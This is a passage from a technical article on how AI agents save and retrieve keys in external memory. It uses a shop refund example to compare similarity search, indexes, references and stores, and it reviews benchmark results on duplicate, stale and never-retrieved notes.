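An agent can also miss a key stored in a deep folder or a long file. The recommended listing goes only two levels deep, so a file further down doesn't appear until the agent opens the right subfolder. Claude's view of a text file cuts off after 16,000 characters, so the agent needs a second call to reach an order number near the end of a long notes file.

### Searching by meaning

With a similarity search, the model retrieves a note by describing it, so it has no memory key to invent. Any reasonable description works. For example, "Ana Ruiz, cracked toaster" and "refund for broken toaster, Ruiz" should find the same note.

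A search may return a real record that is the wrong one. For example, it could confuse a note on Ana's toaster with a note on her office chair, because the two would share many words. Zahn and Chana tested search on facts that differed only in small details, such as how strongly one drug acts on each of two proteins. The right fact came first in only 20% of searches, no better than choosing at random among the similar facts.

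Their remedy is to measure how alike the results are. For $k$ results with vectors $x_1$ to $x_k$, the average similarity is

$$\rho = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

If $\rho$ is above 0.85, the program looks for an exact match on subject and predicate instead of relying on similarity. To make this possible, the store holds each fact as a subject, a predicate, an object and a source. For Ana's fact, these could be "Ana Ruiz's toaster", "order number", "#W5918302" and her message.

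But requiring an exact match brings the regress back. A request for "Ana's broken toaster" would then find nothing, and this happens when the records are hardest to tell apart. A fixed vocabulary for subjects and predicates would help, for the same reason that a naming rule helps with notes.

### A small index in every prompt

An agent might skip a search or a listing if it doesn't suspect there is anything to find. An index avoids this, because the harness puts a short description of each note into every prompt. In the shop, the line "refund-ruiz: toaster, waiting for Ana's answer" would be enough. Once Ana accepts the refund, the agent has both the name of the note and a reason to open it.

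Agents already load skills in this way. *Memorix* (2026) describes a harness that inserts only each skill's name and description, leaving the agent to fetch the full text when it judges the skill relevant. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts each session with an empty context and carries knowledge over in files that contain users' instructions and Claude's own notes.

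An index could also contain the order numbers themselves, which would save the agent a call. That is reasonable if a program writes the index, but risky if the model does, because the model could miscopy a number each time it rewrites the index. In *CarryOn* (2026), the model rewrites a working memory of up to 128 tokens on every turn, and its prompt prohibits copying long IDs there because the exact values remain in the saved tool results.

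The tool calls left in the context can serve as an index too. *CliffCompaction* (2026) drops tool results of more than 500 characters but keeps the name and main arguments of each call, so that the agent can get the result by repeating the call. In this design, the shop's database is the external memory. Ana's order number would stay in the context as an argument of the earlier `get_order` call. Repeating a look-up is harmless, though the record may have changed in the meantime. But if the agent repeated a `refund_order` call, it could refund Ana twice.

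An index entry is useful only while the note it points to exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that deleting a saved result invalidates every pointer to it in older conversations. Even when a pointer is valid, the agent may never follow it, or may load an excerpt that omits the line it needs.

### References that the harness resolves

All these designs show the order number to the model and rely on the model to copy it. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) calls this pass-by-copy, meaning that the program puts a value in the prompt as text. With pass-by-reference, the model uses a name for the value, as an ordinary program does, and the program supplies the value.

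Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, built this for tools with very large outputs. In their example, one tool computes a grid of 2,097,152 numbers that describes a molecule, and another uses the grid to find similar molecules. The grid is far too big for a context window. Each tool therefore gets a wrapper that does three things:

1. It checks whether an argument is a pointer or an ordinary value, and replaces a pointer with the stored data.
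2. It runs the original tool unchanged.
3. It saves the output outside the context and returns a pointer to it.

The model retypes the pointer but never the grid. In the published run, the pointer was `generate_molecule_grid-` followed by a 36-character UUID and `/raw_grid`, 68 characters in total, and the model copied it correctly. If such a pointer replaced a single order number, it would be harder to copy than the number itself, since it is over seven times as long. An alias like "grid-1" would work just as well and be much easier to copy. The wrapper also has to recognise a miscopied pointer. If it treated every unknown string as an ordinary value, it would pass the broken pointer to the tool as data.

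*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a shorter kind of reference. A model can write several calls at once, and a later call can name part of an earlier result. With a tool that finds a customer's orders, Ana's agent could write `find_orders("Ana Ruiz")` and then `refund_order("$1.orders[0].id")`. The program runs the search and puts the first order's number into the refund call. But the model writes both calls before it has seen any results, so if the search returns the chair first, the agent refunds $210 for the wrong item even though the reference resolves correctly. Letting the model see the list before it chooses would be safer. The small model in that study never used such references until it had extra training.

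Models that write code can use variables instead. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that writes a program to call its tools. The agent reaches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other systems. When the agent attaches a meeting transcript to a customer's file, the program passes the transcript directly from one tool to the other. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript would pass through the model twice, and Anthropic warns that models may make more mistakes when they copy large documents or complex data between calls.

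*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) uses a support agent as its main example. The program passes the model the customer's order as a live Python object. For large values, the model sees the variable's name and a short preview, which gives the type, the true length and a few items from each end. The model writes code that uses the variable. One of the functions it can call checks whether the order arrived within the last 30 days. In Ana's case, the model could write `refund_order(order.id)` without writing out the order number.

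The model can still misspell a variable's name. Python then normally stops with an error, unless the misspelling is the name of another variable. The model can also choose the wrong variable, so `toaster_order` and `chair_order` would be better names than `order1` and `order2`.

References have a limited life, however. In Furgale and colleagues' system, ordinary variables disappear when the agent finishes the current task, while values attached to the agent object can last longer. If Ana comes back the next day and a new agent takes over, it needs a list, a search or an index to find her order again. References are most useful for keys that pass from one call to the next within a task.

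### Saving a key in time, under the right name

A key can be retrieved only if the agent or the harness saved it. Anthropic instructs Claude, when using the memory tool, to assume that its context could be reset at any moment and to record its progress as it works. MemGPT warns the model when its context is 70% full for the same purpose. Both rely on the model to judge which details matter, and a model may well save "Ana wants a refund for her toaster" without the key. It is safer for the harness to save messages and tool results itself, as MemGPT does with messages, and for the model to write only the description.

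Names can also collide, because the naming rule gives every customer called Ruiz the same note. Anthropic recommends returning an error when a file with the requested name already exists. But the tool's description for Claude reads "creates or overwrites", and developers may allow overwriting. If the shop allowed it, Ana's agent could later read a valid key that belonged to another customer. Giving each customer a separate folder prevents this.

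### When an invented value enters the store

Suppose Ana's agent loses her order number before saving it, then invents one and runs `write("refund-ruiz", "#W5918274, cracked toaster, $48")`. The next day, the agent reads the note, which puts the invented number in its context. A harness that checks only whether a key appears in the context would then accept the number. Lin and colleagues describe the general problem as an agent assuming that its memory is accurate without validating it.

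How often this happens with identifiers is unclear, but there is some evidence from compaction summaries, which are also notes that a model writes for later use. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from the agent system OpenClaw. For each entry, a second model estimated whether the content came from a tool's output or from the previous summary:

| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
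|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The identifiers were by far the most reliable part. Even so, 3.4% comes to about 490 unsupported entries, or roughly three for every four summaries. Most of these may not be inventions. Min and Chen describe the percentages as upper bounds, and their definition doesn't count the user's request as a source, so it would flag an order number that appeared only in Ana's message. The definition can also undercount inventions, because it accepts anything in the previous summary. An invented number would count as unsupported only once, even if every later summary repeated it.

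Unsupported entries in a summary can cause an agent to fail. Of 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced, 29 failed because the agent acted on a particular summary entry, and 22 of those entries had no support in any tool's output. Most were instructions rather than identifiers. In one run, a user asked the agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary described the task as sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found.

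Memory libraries can also store a model's mistakes as facts about the user. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems on conversations in which the assistant mentioned false details that the user never confirmed. On the shorter of two sets of conversations, five systems saved between 19% and 55% of these details. Memobase saved the fewest, but it also missed about 85% of the true details, so it may have saved less of everything.

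*MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a system answered a question although the conversation contained no answer. It traces 97.7% of these errors to the writing step, when unsupported or overgeneralised content entered the memory. A high figure was likely, because the method attributes each error to the earliest step that went wrong, and retrieval can't miss an answer that doesn't exist. The finding still fits the case of Ana's note, where the later steps would all work correctly and return a wrong number.

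The easiest time to check an order number is when the agent saves the note. The harness can look for order numbers in the text and call `get_order` on each one before it accepts the note. That would stop #W5918274, which matches no order, but not #W5918320, which is Tom's order. To catch a key that is valid but wrong, the harness could save the customer's name and the item from the order record next to the number. The note would then read "#W5918320, Tom Blake, headphones", and the mismatch with Ana's toaster would be visible before the agent paid anyone.

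## What tests of external memory have found

Most tests of external memory score the agent's final answer. Some also check whether the right record reached the model's context, but very few report whether the keys the agent asked for existed. Suppose Ana's agent saved a note about a refund under a different key, then calls `read("ruiz-refund")`, gets "not found" and tells her that it has no record of a refund. A test that scores only final answers would record the same failure if the agent had never saved the note or never tried to read it.

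### Counting keys that don't exist

For a key-value store, the missing figure would be cheap to collect. If the agent makes $T$ reads, and asks for key $k_t$ when the store holds the set of keys $S_t$, the share of reads that ask for a missing key is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[k_t \notin S_t]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the key is missing and 0 if it exists. A harness already makes this comparison whenever it returns "not found", so it would only have to keep count. To separate invented keys from stale ones, it would also have to save the context of each failed read.

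One reason for the gap is that many memory systems fetch notes by similarity, so the model never writes a key. Some key-value designs can also find a note when the key is wrong. In *VehicleMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of in-car assistants with several users, the agent can list every key, and its search accepts partial matches, so "ruiz" would find "refund-ruiz". Zheng and colleagues, who defined structural hallucination, compared only versions of their system whose design made it impossible.

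The closest thing to a published count comes from *Knowing the Store* (2026), in which Mullick and Tüzün examined A-MEM, the system that SCG-MEM outscored on LoCoMo. Each note in A-MEM can hold links to related notes. Their copy contained 11,319 notes and 23,186 links, and none of the links led to an existing note. A software mismatch seems more likely than a model inventing links one at a time, since a model that was guessing would probably hit a real note occasionally. Mullick and Tüzün didn't compare their copy with the original implementation, so the fault may lie in how they installed it.

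### The leaderboard's memory tests

The Berkeley leaderboard, which includes the missing-parameter test, added memory tests in version 4. According to EvalScope, preliminary requests first fill the memory. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that the model must then answer questions from a saved snapshot of that memory instead of the earlier conversation. There are 155 questions for each of three stores: a key-value store, a vector store that the model searches by similarity, and a running summary. In EvalScope's sample output, memory makes up half of the "agentic" score, and so a fifth of the overall score.

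The score depends on the final answer, so it measures saving, fetching and answering together. In *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking got 17 answers right with the key-value store (10.97%), 25 with the vector store (16.13%) and 65 with the summary (41.94%). *TriAxialKV* (2026), a study of how to compress a model's working data, found the same order for two other models. The highest scores in the table below come from *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 4 31B with several agent designs, including the paper's own.

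| Model and agent | Key-value | Vector | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 11.0% | 16.1% | 41.9% |
| The same model after training on long texts | 16.8% | 16.8% | 40.0% |
| Falcon3-10B | 10.5% | 16.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0% | 18.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B with LATS, an earlier search method | 44.5% | 49.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B with PORA's agent, short reasoning only | 74.2% | 71.0% | 79.4% |
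| Gemma 4 31B with PORA in full | 77.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

All of these models are open, so the table is a poor guide to what the leading closed models would score.

### Why the key-value store came last

For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the key-value and vector stores differed by only eight questions, which could be chance, but the summary's lead is far too large for that. The summary probably did better because the model has less to do when it can read its memory as a single text. With a key-value store, the model has to divide what it hears into entries, name each one and later look up the right name. A vector store doesn't require an exact name, but the model still has to decide what to search for.

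It is unclear from the scores which of these steps failed, but two results suggest that the store itself was not the main problem. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the tool-calling model xLAM on individual memory calls. They rewarded it for performing operations in the right order and for saving text containing the terms a later answer would need. Its key-value score rose from 11.48% to 41.94% with the same kind of store. The stores also don't always rank in the same order. Gemma-4-26B, before any such training, scored 36.8% with the key-value store and 28.4% with the vector store.

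Gemma 4 31B's scores also varied widely by method. It answered between 18.1% and 44.5% of the key-value questions with existing methods, and 77.4% with PORA's agent. PORA is a method for deciding when an agent should reason at length, but this explains little of the difference, because the same agent scored 74.2% with short reasoning at every step. About 30 of the 33 points over the best earlier method must therefore come from other features of the agent. Some could come from its prompt, which includes guidance on naming, listing and merging keys, but Yan and colleagues don't test that guidance separately.

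A key-value store can thus look like a bad form of memory because the agent names its keys badly, as the regress objection predicts. But a model could also score 11% because it saves too little, and then better keys would not help.

### Duplicate notes

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, traced each failure to a particular step. In their test, a user planning a trip states five constraints, such as being vegetarian, in the first three turns of a conversation. In the sixth turn, the user asks the agent to list them all. The agent sees only the last four messages, so the constraints are no longer in its context. Khan and Lipizzi ran four models five times under each of five conditions.

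Without any form of memory, the agents recalled none of the constraints in any run. Telling them that old messages would disappear made no difference. The other three conditions gave these averages out of five:

| Model | Restates all constraints in every reply | Can save and search notes | Can save and search notes, with duplicates blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| gpt-5-mini | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
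| gpt-5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| gpt-5.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The store kept all 244 notes that the agents saved. (In an earlier set of runs, a bug had given different notes the same identifier and destroyed 47% of them, so a store can lose data if its keys collide.) The agents still lost 18 constraints because of how they saved and searched for notes. They couldn't see their earlier saves, so they saved some constraints up to four times in different words. They searched the store only once, at the end, and the search returned at most eight notes. In a store of 11 to 17 notes, copies of one constraint could push another out of the results. All the missing constraints came from stores of that size, and every run with ten notes or fewer was perfect.

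To test this explanation, Khan and Lipizzi added a check before each save. The harness looked up the most similar note already in the store and skipped the save if the similarity was 0.70 or higher. They chose that threshold based on the earlier runs, in which the similarity between notes about different constraints never exceeded 0.496. The tool replied "saved" either way, so the model's side of the conversation didn't change. The check blocked 109 duplicates and no new constraints, and 18 of the 20 runs were perfect. In one of the other two, the agent never saved a constraint, and in the second, the check missed some duplicates, including "Traveler is vegetarian" and "User is vegetarian".

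Restating the constraints was simpler and did slightly better, but it costs more as a conversation grows because the model must rewrite every fact in every reply. In a 25-turn version, restating cost 23 to 58% more than having no memory, depending on the model, while the store with the duplicate check cost 0 to 26% more. Restating lost nothing over 24 consecutive copies, which suggests it works well for facts like a user's diet, but the test included no long identifiers, which are much easier to miscopy.

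### One fact under several keys

The duplicates in the travel test agreed with each other. A more serious problem arises when a fact changes and the new version doesn't replace the old one. Suppose Ana decides she wants an exchange instead of a refund. If the agent saves this under "refund-ruiz", it overwrites the old note, but if it chooses "toaster-ruiz", the store contains both notes. With the naming habits assumed for the regress objection, the agent would choose the same name only 46% of the time.

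*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a store returns an outdated version of a fact. The benchmark has 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team, and uses 468 of them for the final test. The store receives the versions of each fact in order and then gets a question about the present, such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" A store that kept everything and searched by similarity put an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions. This is to be expected, since the old and new versions match the question about equally well.

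A store can avoid this by keeping one entry per fact and overwriting it, but it has to detect when two statements concern the same fact. Murshed compared several ways of matching such statements. In the easier condition, every statement gave the person's or organisation's full name. In the harder one, every statement after the first used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

| How the store recognises the same fact | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short forms |
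|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, and keeps everything | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Similar wording | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact full name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Closest spelling in a list of full names | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| The same, and also used to interpret the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Murshed supplies the correct match | 97.9% | 82.7% |

The exact-name method fails like an agent that files Ana's notes under two names. When names were shortened, it scattered 89.3% of the facts over more than one entry. Matching each name to the closest spelling recovered most of the loss, and doing the same for names in the questions recovered more. These results support using one program to convert names to a standard form, both when an agent stores a note and when a later request asks for it. But the questions always used full names, so they were easier to match than many real requests would be.

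Returning the current version of a record first isn't always enough for a model to answer correctly. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same first result for all 468 questions, so they would have scored the same on a test of only that result. One store had overwritten the old versions, while the other had kept them and returned them lower in the list. Answering from the top five results, qwen2.5:14b was right 98.3% of the time without the old versions and 32.7% with them. For glm-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%.

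Showing the year beside each statement nearly closed the gap. qwen2.5:14b was then right 98.3% of the time with either store, and glm-4.6 was right 97.2% and 95.7% of the time. A shop could therefore keep old notes for its records as long as every note has a reliable date visible to the model.

Murshed also ran existing memory systems on 150 of the facts, with full names throughout. The version that came first and the answers of qwen2.5:14b were as follows:

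| System | Current version first | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| Mem0, version 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 72.0% |
| Graphiti, as installed | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, using its own marks for outdated facts | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| ERASE, run by glm-4.6 | 95.3% | 98.0% |

Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as outdated, but its default search ignored the marks. ERASE uses a language model to rewrite or delete the stored facts closest to each new one. It did best in this group, but when it used the smaller qwen2.5:14b, it also deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts, no version remained in the results.

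In Mem0 2.0.11, 62% of the memories carried an identifier belonging to a different person or organisation from the one in their text. Murshed couldn't explain this, and the same version worked correctly in a small separate test. If this happened in the shop, a request for Ana's order could succeed but return Tom's, even though the agent had written the right key.

### What a list of names can tell an agent

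Scattering facts over several keys also limits what an agent can learn from an index. Mullick and Tüzün tested whether a model can tell, before fetching anything, that a store holds an outdated record on the subject of a question. They gave the model only the names of the stored attributes, such as "trip_plan", and the number of current, replaced, cancelled or expired records, without any of the values.

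The test paired each of 148 questions with three versions of a store, for 444 items in total. One question was "What should I expect during my next Brazil Carnival trip?" In one version the trip was going ahead, in another the user had cancelled it, and in the third there was no trip. Since the question stayed the same, the model could not guess the answer from the question's wording. The score is the probability that a model rates a store with an outdated record above one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

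Mullick and Tüzün compared five language models with a simple program that measured how similar the question was to each name in the list of replaced attributes. With lists averaging 2.6 names, the program scored 0.92 for replaced facts, and none of the models reliably beat it. They then padded the lists to 60 names, longer than those written by the stores they tested. The program's score fell to 0.74, and the scores of GPT-4.1 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 also fell. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07. An index can therefore stop working for some models as it grows. The result for Opus 5 is less certain because it answered each item only once with the long lists, compared with five times with the short ones.

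The standard summary counted cancelled and expired records without naming them. In the Carnival example, the number of cancelled records rose from zero to one, but nothing linked that record to the trip. The three stronger models made some use of the counts, and the two smaller ones didn't. When the summary also named these records, Haiku 4.5's score on all questions rose from 0.76 to 0.88. In the shop's index, "refund-ruiz: cancelled" would be more useful than "1 cancelled refund".

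An accurate index also depends on accurate records. FR-Bank, Mullick and Tüzün's own memory system, marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as outdated, when only about 102 should have been. On a wider set of 661 questions, replacing the correct summary with FR-Bank's lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 0.73 to 0.60 and Haiku 4.5's from 0.82 to 0.71. Scattered keys made repairs difficult. Of 272 outdated lines that were not marked, 187 were under a different key from their marked copy, so searching under that copy's key would have missed them.

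Attribute names also helped with fetching records. In 104 of the 661 questions, the agent needed to see an outdated record to avoid relying on it. An ordinary similarity search that returned five records found the outdated record in 54 of them. Adding outdated records whose attribute name matched the question raised this to 85 and increased the average number of records returned only from 5.0 to about 5.5. A program could do the matching as well as a language model. However, Mullick and Tüzün didn't score the final answers, and all their memory stores described invented people, so it is unclear how much a working agent would gain.

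### Facts the agent never looks up

An agent looks for a note only if something suggests that the note matters. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark built around requests that give no such hint. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the request and the allergy note have no words in common.

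Each fact appeared in the middle of a long history, and 38 more conversations followed before the test. Li and colleagues then asked for the fact directly and, separately, made the request for which it mattered. They also checked whether the fact had reached the model's context. GPT-5-mini wrote all the answers. These are the results with the larger of two similarity models:

| Memory | Recalled the fact when asked | Fact in context when needed | Used the fact when needed |
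|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| A-RAG | 93.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| xMemory | 91.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Mem0 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Plain similarity search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Fact placed in the prompt | | 100.0% | 84.0% |

None of the six memory systems used the fact in more than 14.4% of cases, even though most recalled it almost perfectly on request. GPT-5-mini used the fact in 84.0% of cases when it was in the prompt, so the model was able to make the connection. MemoryOS answered correctly more often than it had the fact in context, so some of its correct answers probably came from general warnings. A-RAG could search up to 15 times per request, but this didn't help because nothing in the request pointed to a search for allergies.

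Putting a short profile in every prompt worked much better. After each conversation, GPT-5-mini rewrote a file of at most 200 lines, and the harness put the whole file in the prompt. This raised use of the fact to 68.8%, with 98.4% recall on request. MemoryOS also keeps a profile in the prompt, so a profile isn't enough if it leaves out the important facts. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, and the scoring didn't penalize needless warnings. These problems may have raised the absolute scores, but neither is likely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

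The shop's refund is an easier case, because Ana's request and the note both mention the toaster. But suppose she mentions that she is moving house and later asks for a replacement toaster. Nothing in that request resembles a note about moving, so the agent could send the toaster to her old address, which would be a real record under a valid key. A harness could prevent this by always showing the customer's current details before an order ships.

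Slow look-ups can also keep an agent from checking its store. In a separate experiment, Khan and Lipizzi had two models sort 24 security alerts, half of which repeated earlier ones in different words. Before each investigation, the harness checked the store for an earlier one, but it allowed only 100 milliseconds of look-ups per turn. With a store inside the same program, the agents repeated none of the 12 duplicates. When each look-up took an extra 110 milliseconds, no check fitted within the limit, and the agents repeated an average of 7.2 of the 12. The store's answers would have been correct in both cases. Khan and Lipizzi chose the limit, and a shop that pays refunds could wait a tenth of a second.

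### Sorting the failures

In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) divide memory failures into four kinds: the system doesn't store a fact, its summary drops an important detail, its search misses a stored fact, or the model misuses a fact it has received. They tested Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem on tasks designed to provoke particular failures. To classify each failure, a language model compared the original facts with everything stored and everything the search returned. Its classifications matched human labels 98.4% of the time.

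Most failures came from summaries and searches. In one case, a character built clockwork figures only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10. The summary kept the figures and the link to motivation but dropped the number, much as Ana's summary dropped the order number. Only Mem0 often failed to store a fact at all, because it made too few save calls to cover a long description. A stronger model inside the memory system improved the score little and sometimes lowered it. Returning more notes helped mainly where the search had missed the relevant ones.

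These categories don't separate the ways in which a key can fail. A fact passes Garg and colleagues' storage check even if the system has attached it to the wrong person, and a search failure could be a wrong key, a poor query or no query. For an agent with a key-value store, a finer division is more useful:

| Failure | Example from the shop | Evidence from tests | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
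| Never saved | The note says "cracked toaster" without the order number | Mem0 left out details of long descriptions | The value is nowhere in the store |
| Saved under another key | The exchange is under "toaster-ruiz" and the refund under "refund-ruiz" | Murshed's exact-name method scattered 89.3% of facts when names were shortened | The value is in the store, under a key the agent didn't use |
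| Never looked up | The agent sends a toaster without checking for a new address | At most 12.0% of needed facts reached the context in Li and colleagues' test of six systems | The log contains no read or search for the fact |
| Looked up under a key that doesn't exist | `read("ruiz-refund")` | No rate for agents' own reads; all of A-MEM's links failed in one installation | The log contains a "not found" |
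| Fetched but out of date | The agent reads "refund-ruiz" and pays, although Ana now wants an exchange | Similarity search put an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions | A newer version exists in the store or in the conversation |

The systems in Li and colleagues' test ran a search for every request but never searched for the fact that mattered, and "never looked up" is accurate only in that sense. The remedies also differ, because a reminder to check memory won't restore a number that the agent never saved, and a larger store won't help an agent that searches for the wrong name.

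Inconsistent naming can cause several of these failures at different times. Suppose the agent uses "refund-ruiz" and "ruiz-refund" interchangeably. While only one note exists, reading the other name returns "not found", which the harness can detect. Once the agent has saved notes under both names, every read succeeds, and the count of missing keys falls to zero. The agent may then act on the older note, with no error message to indicate that a newer one exists.
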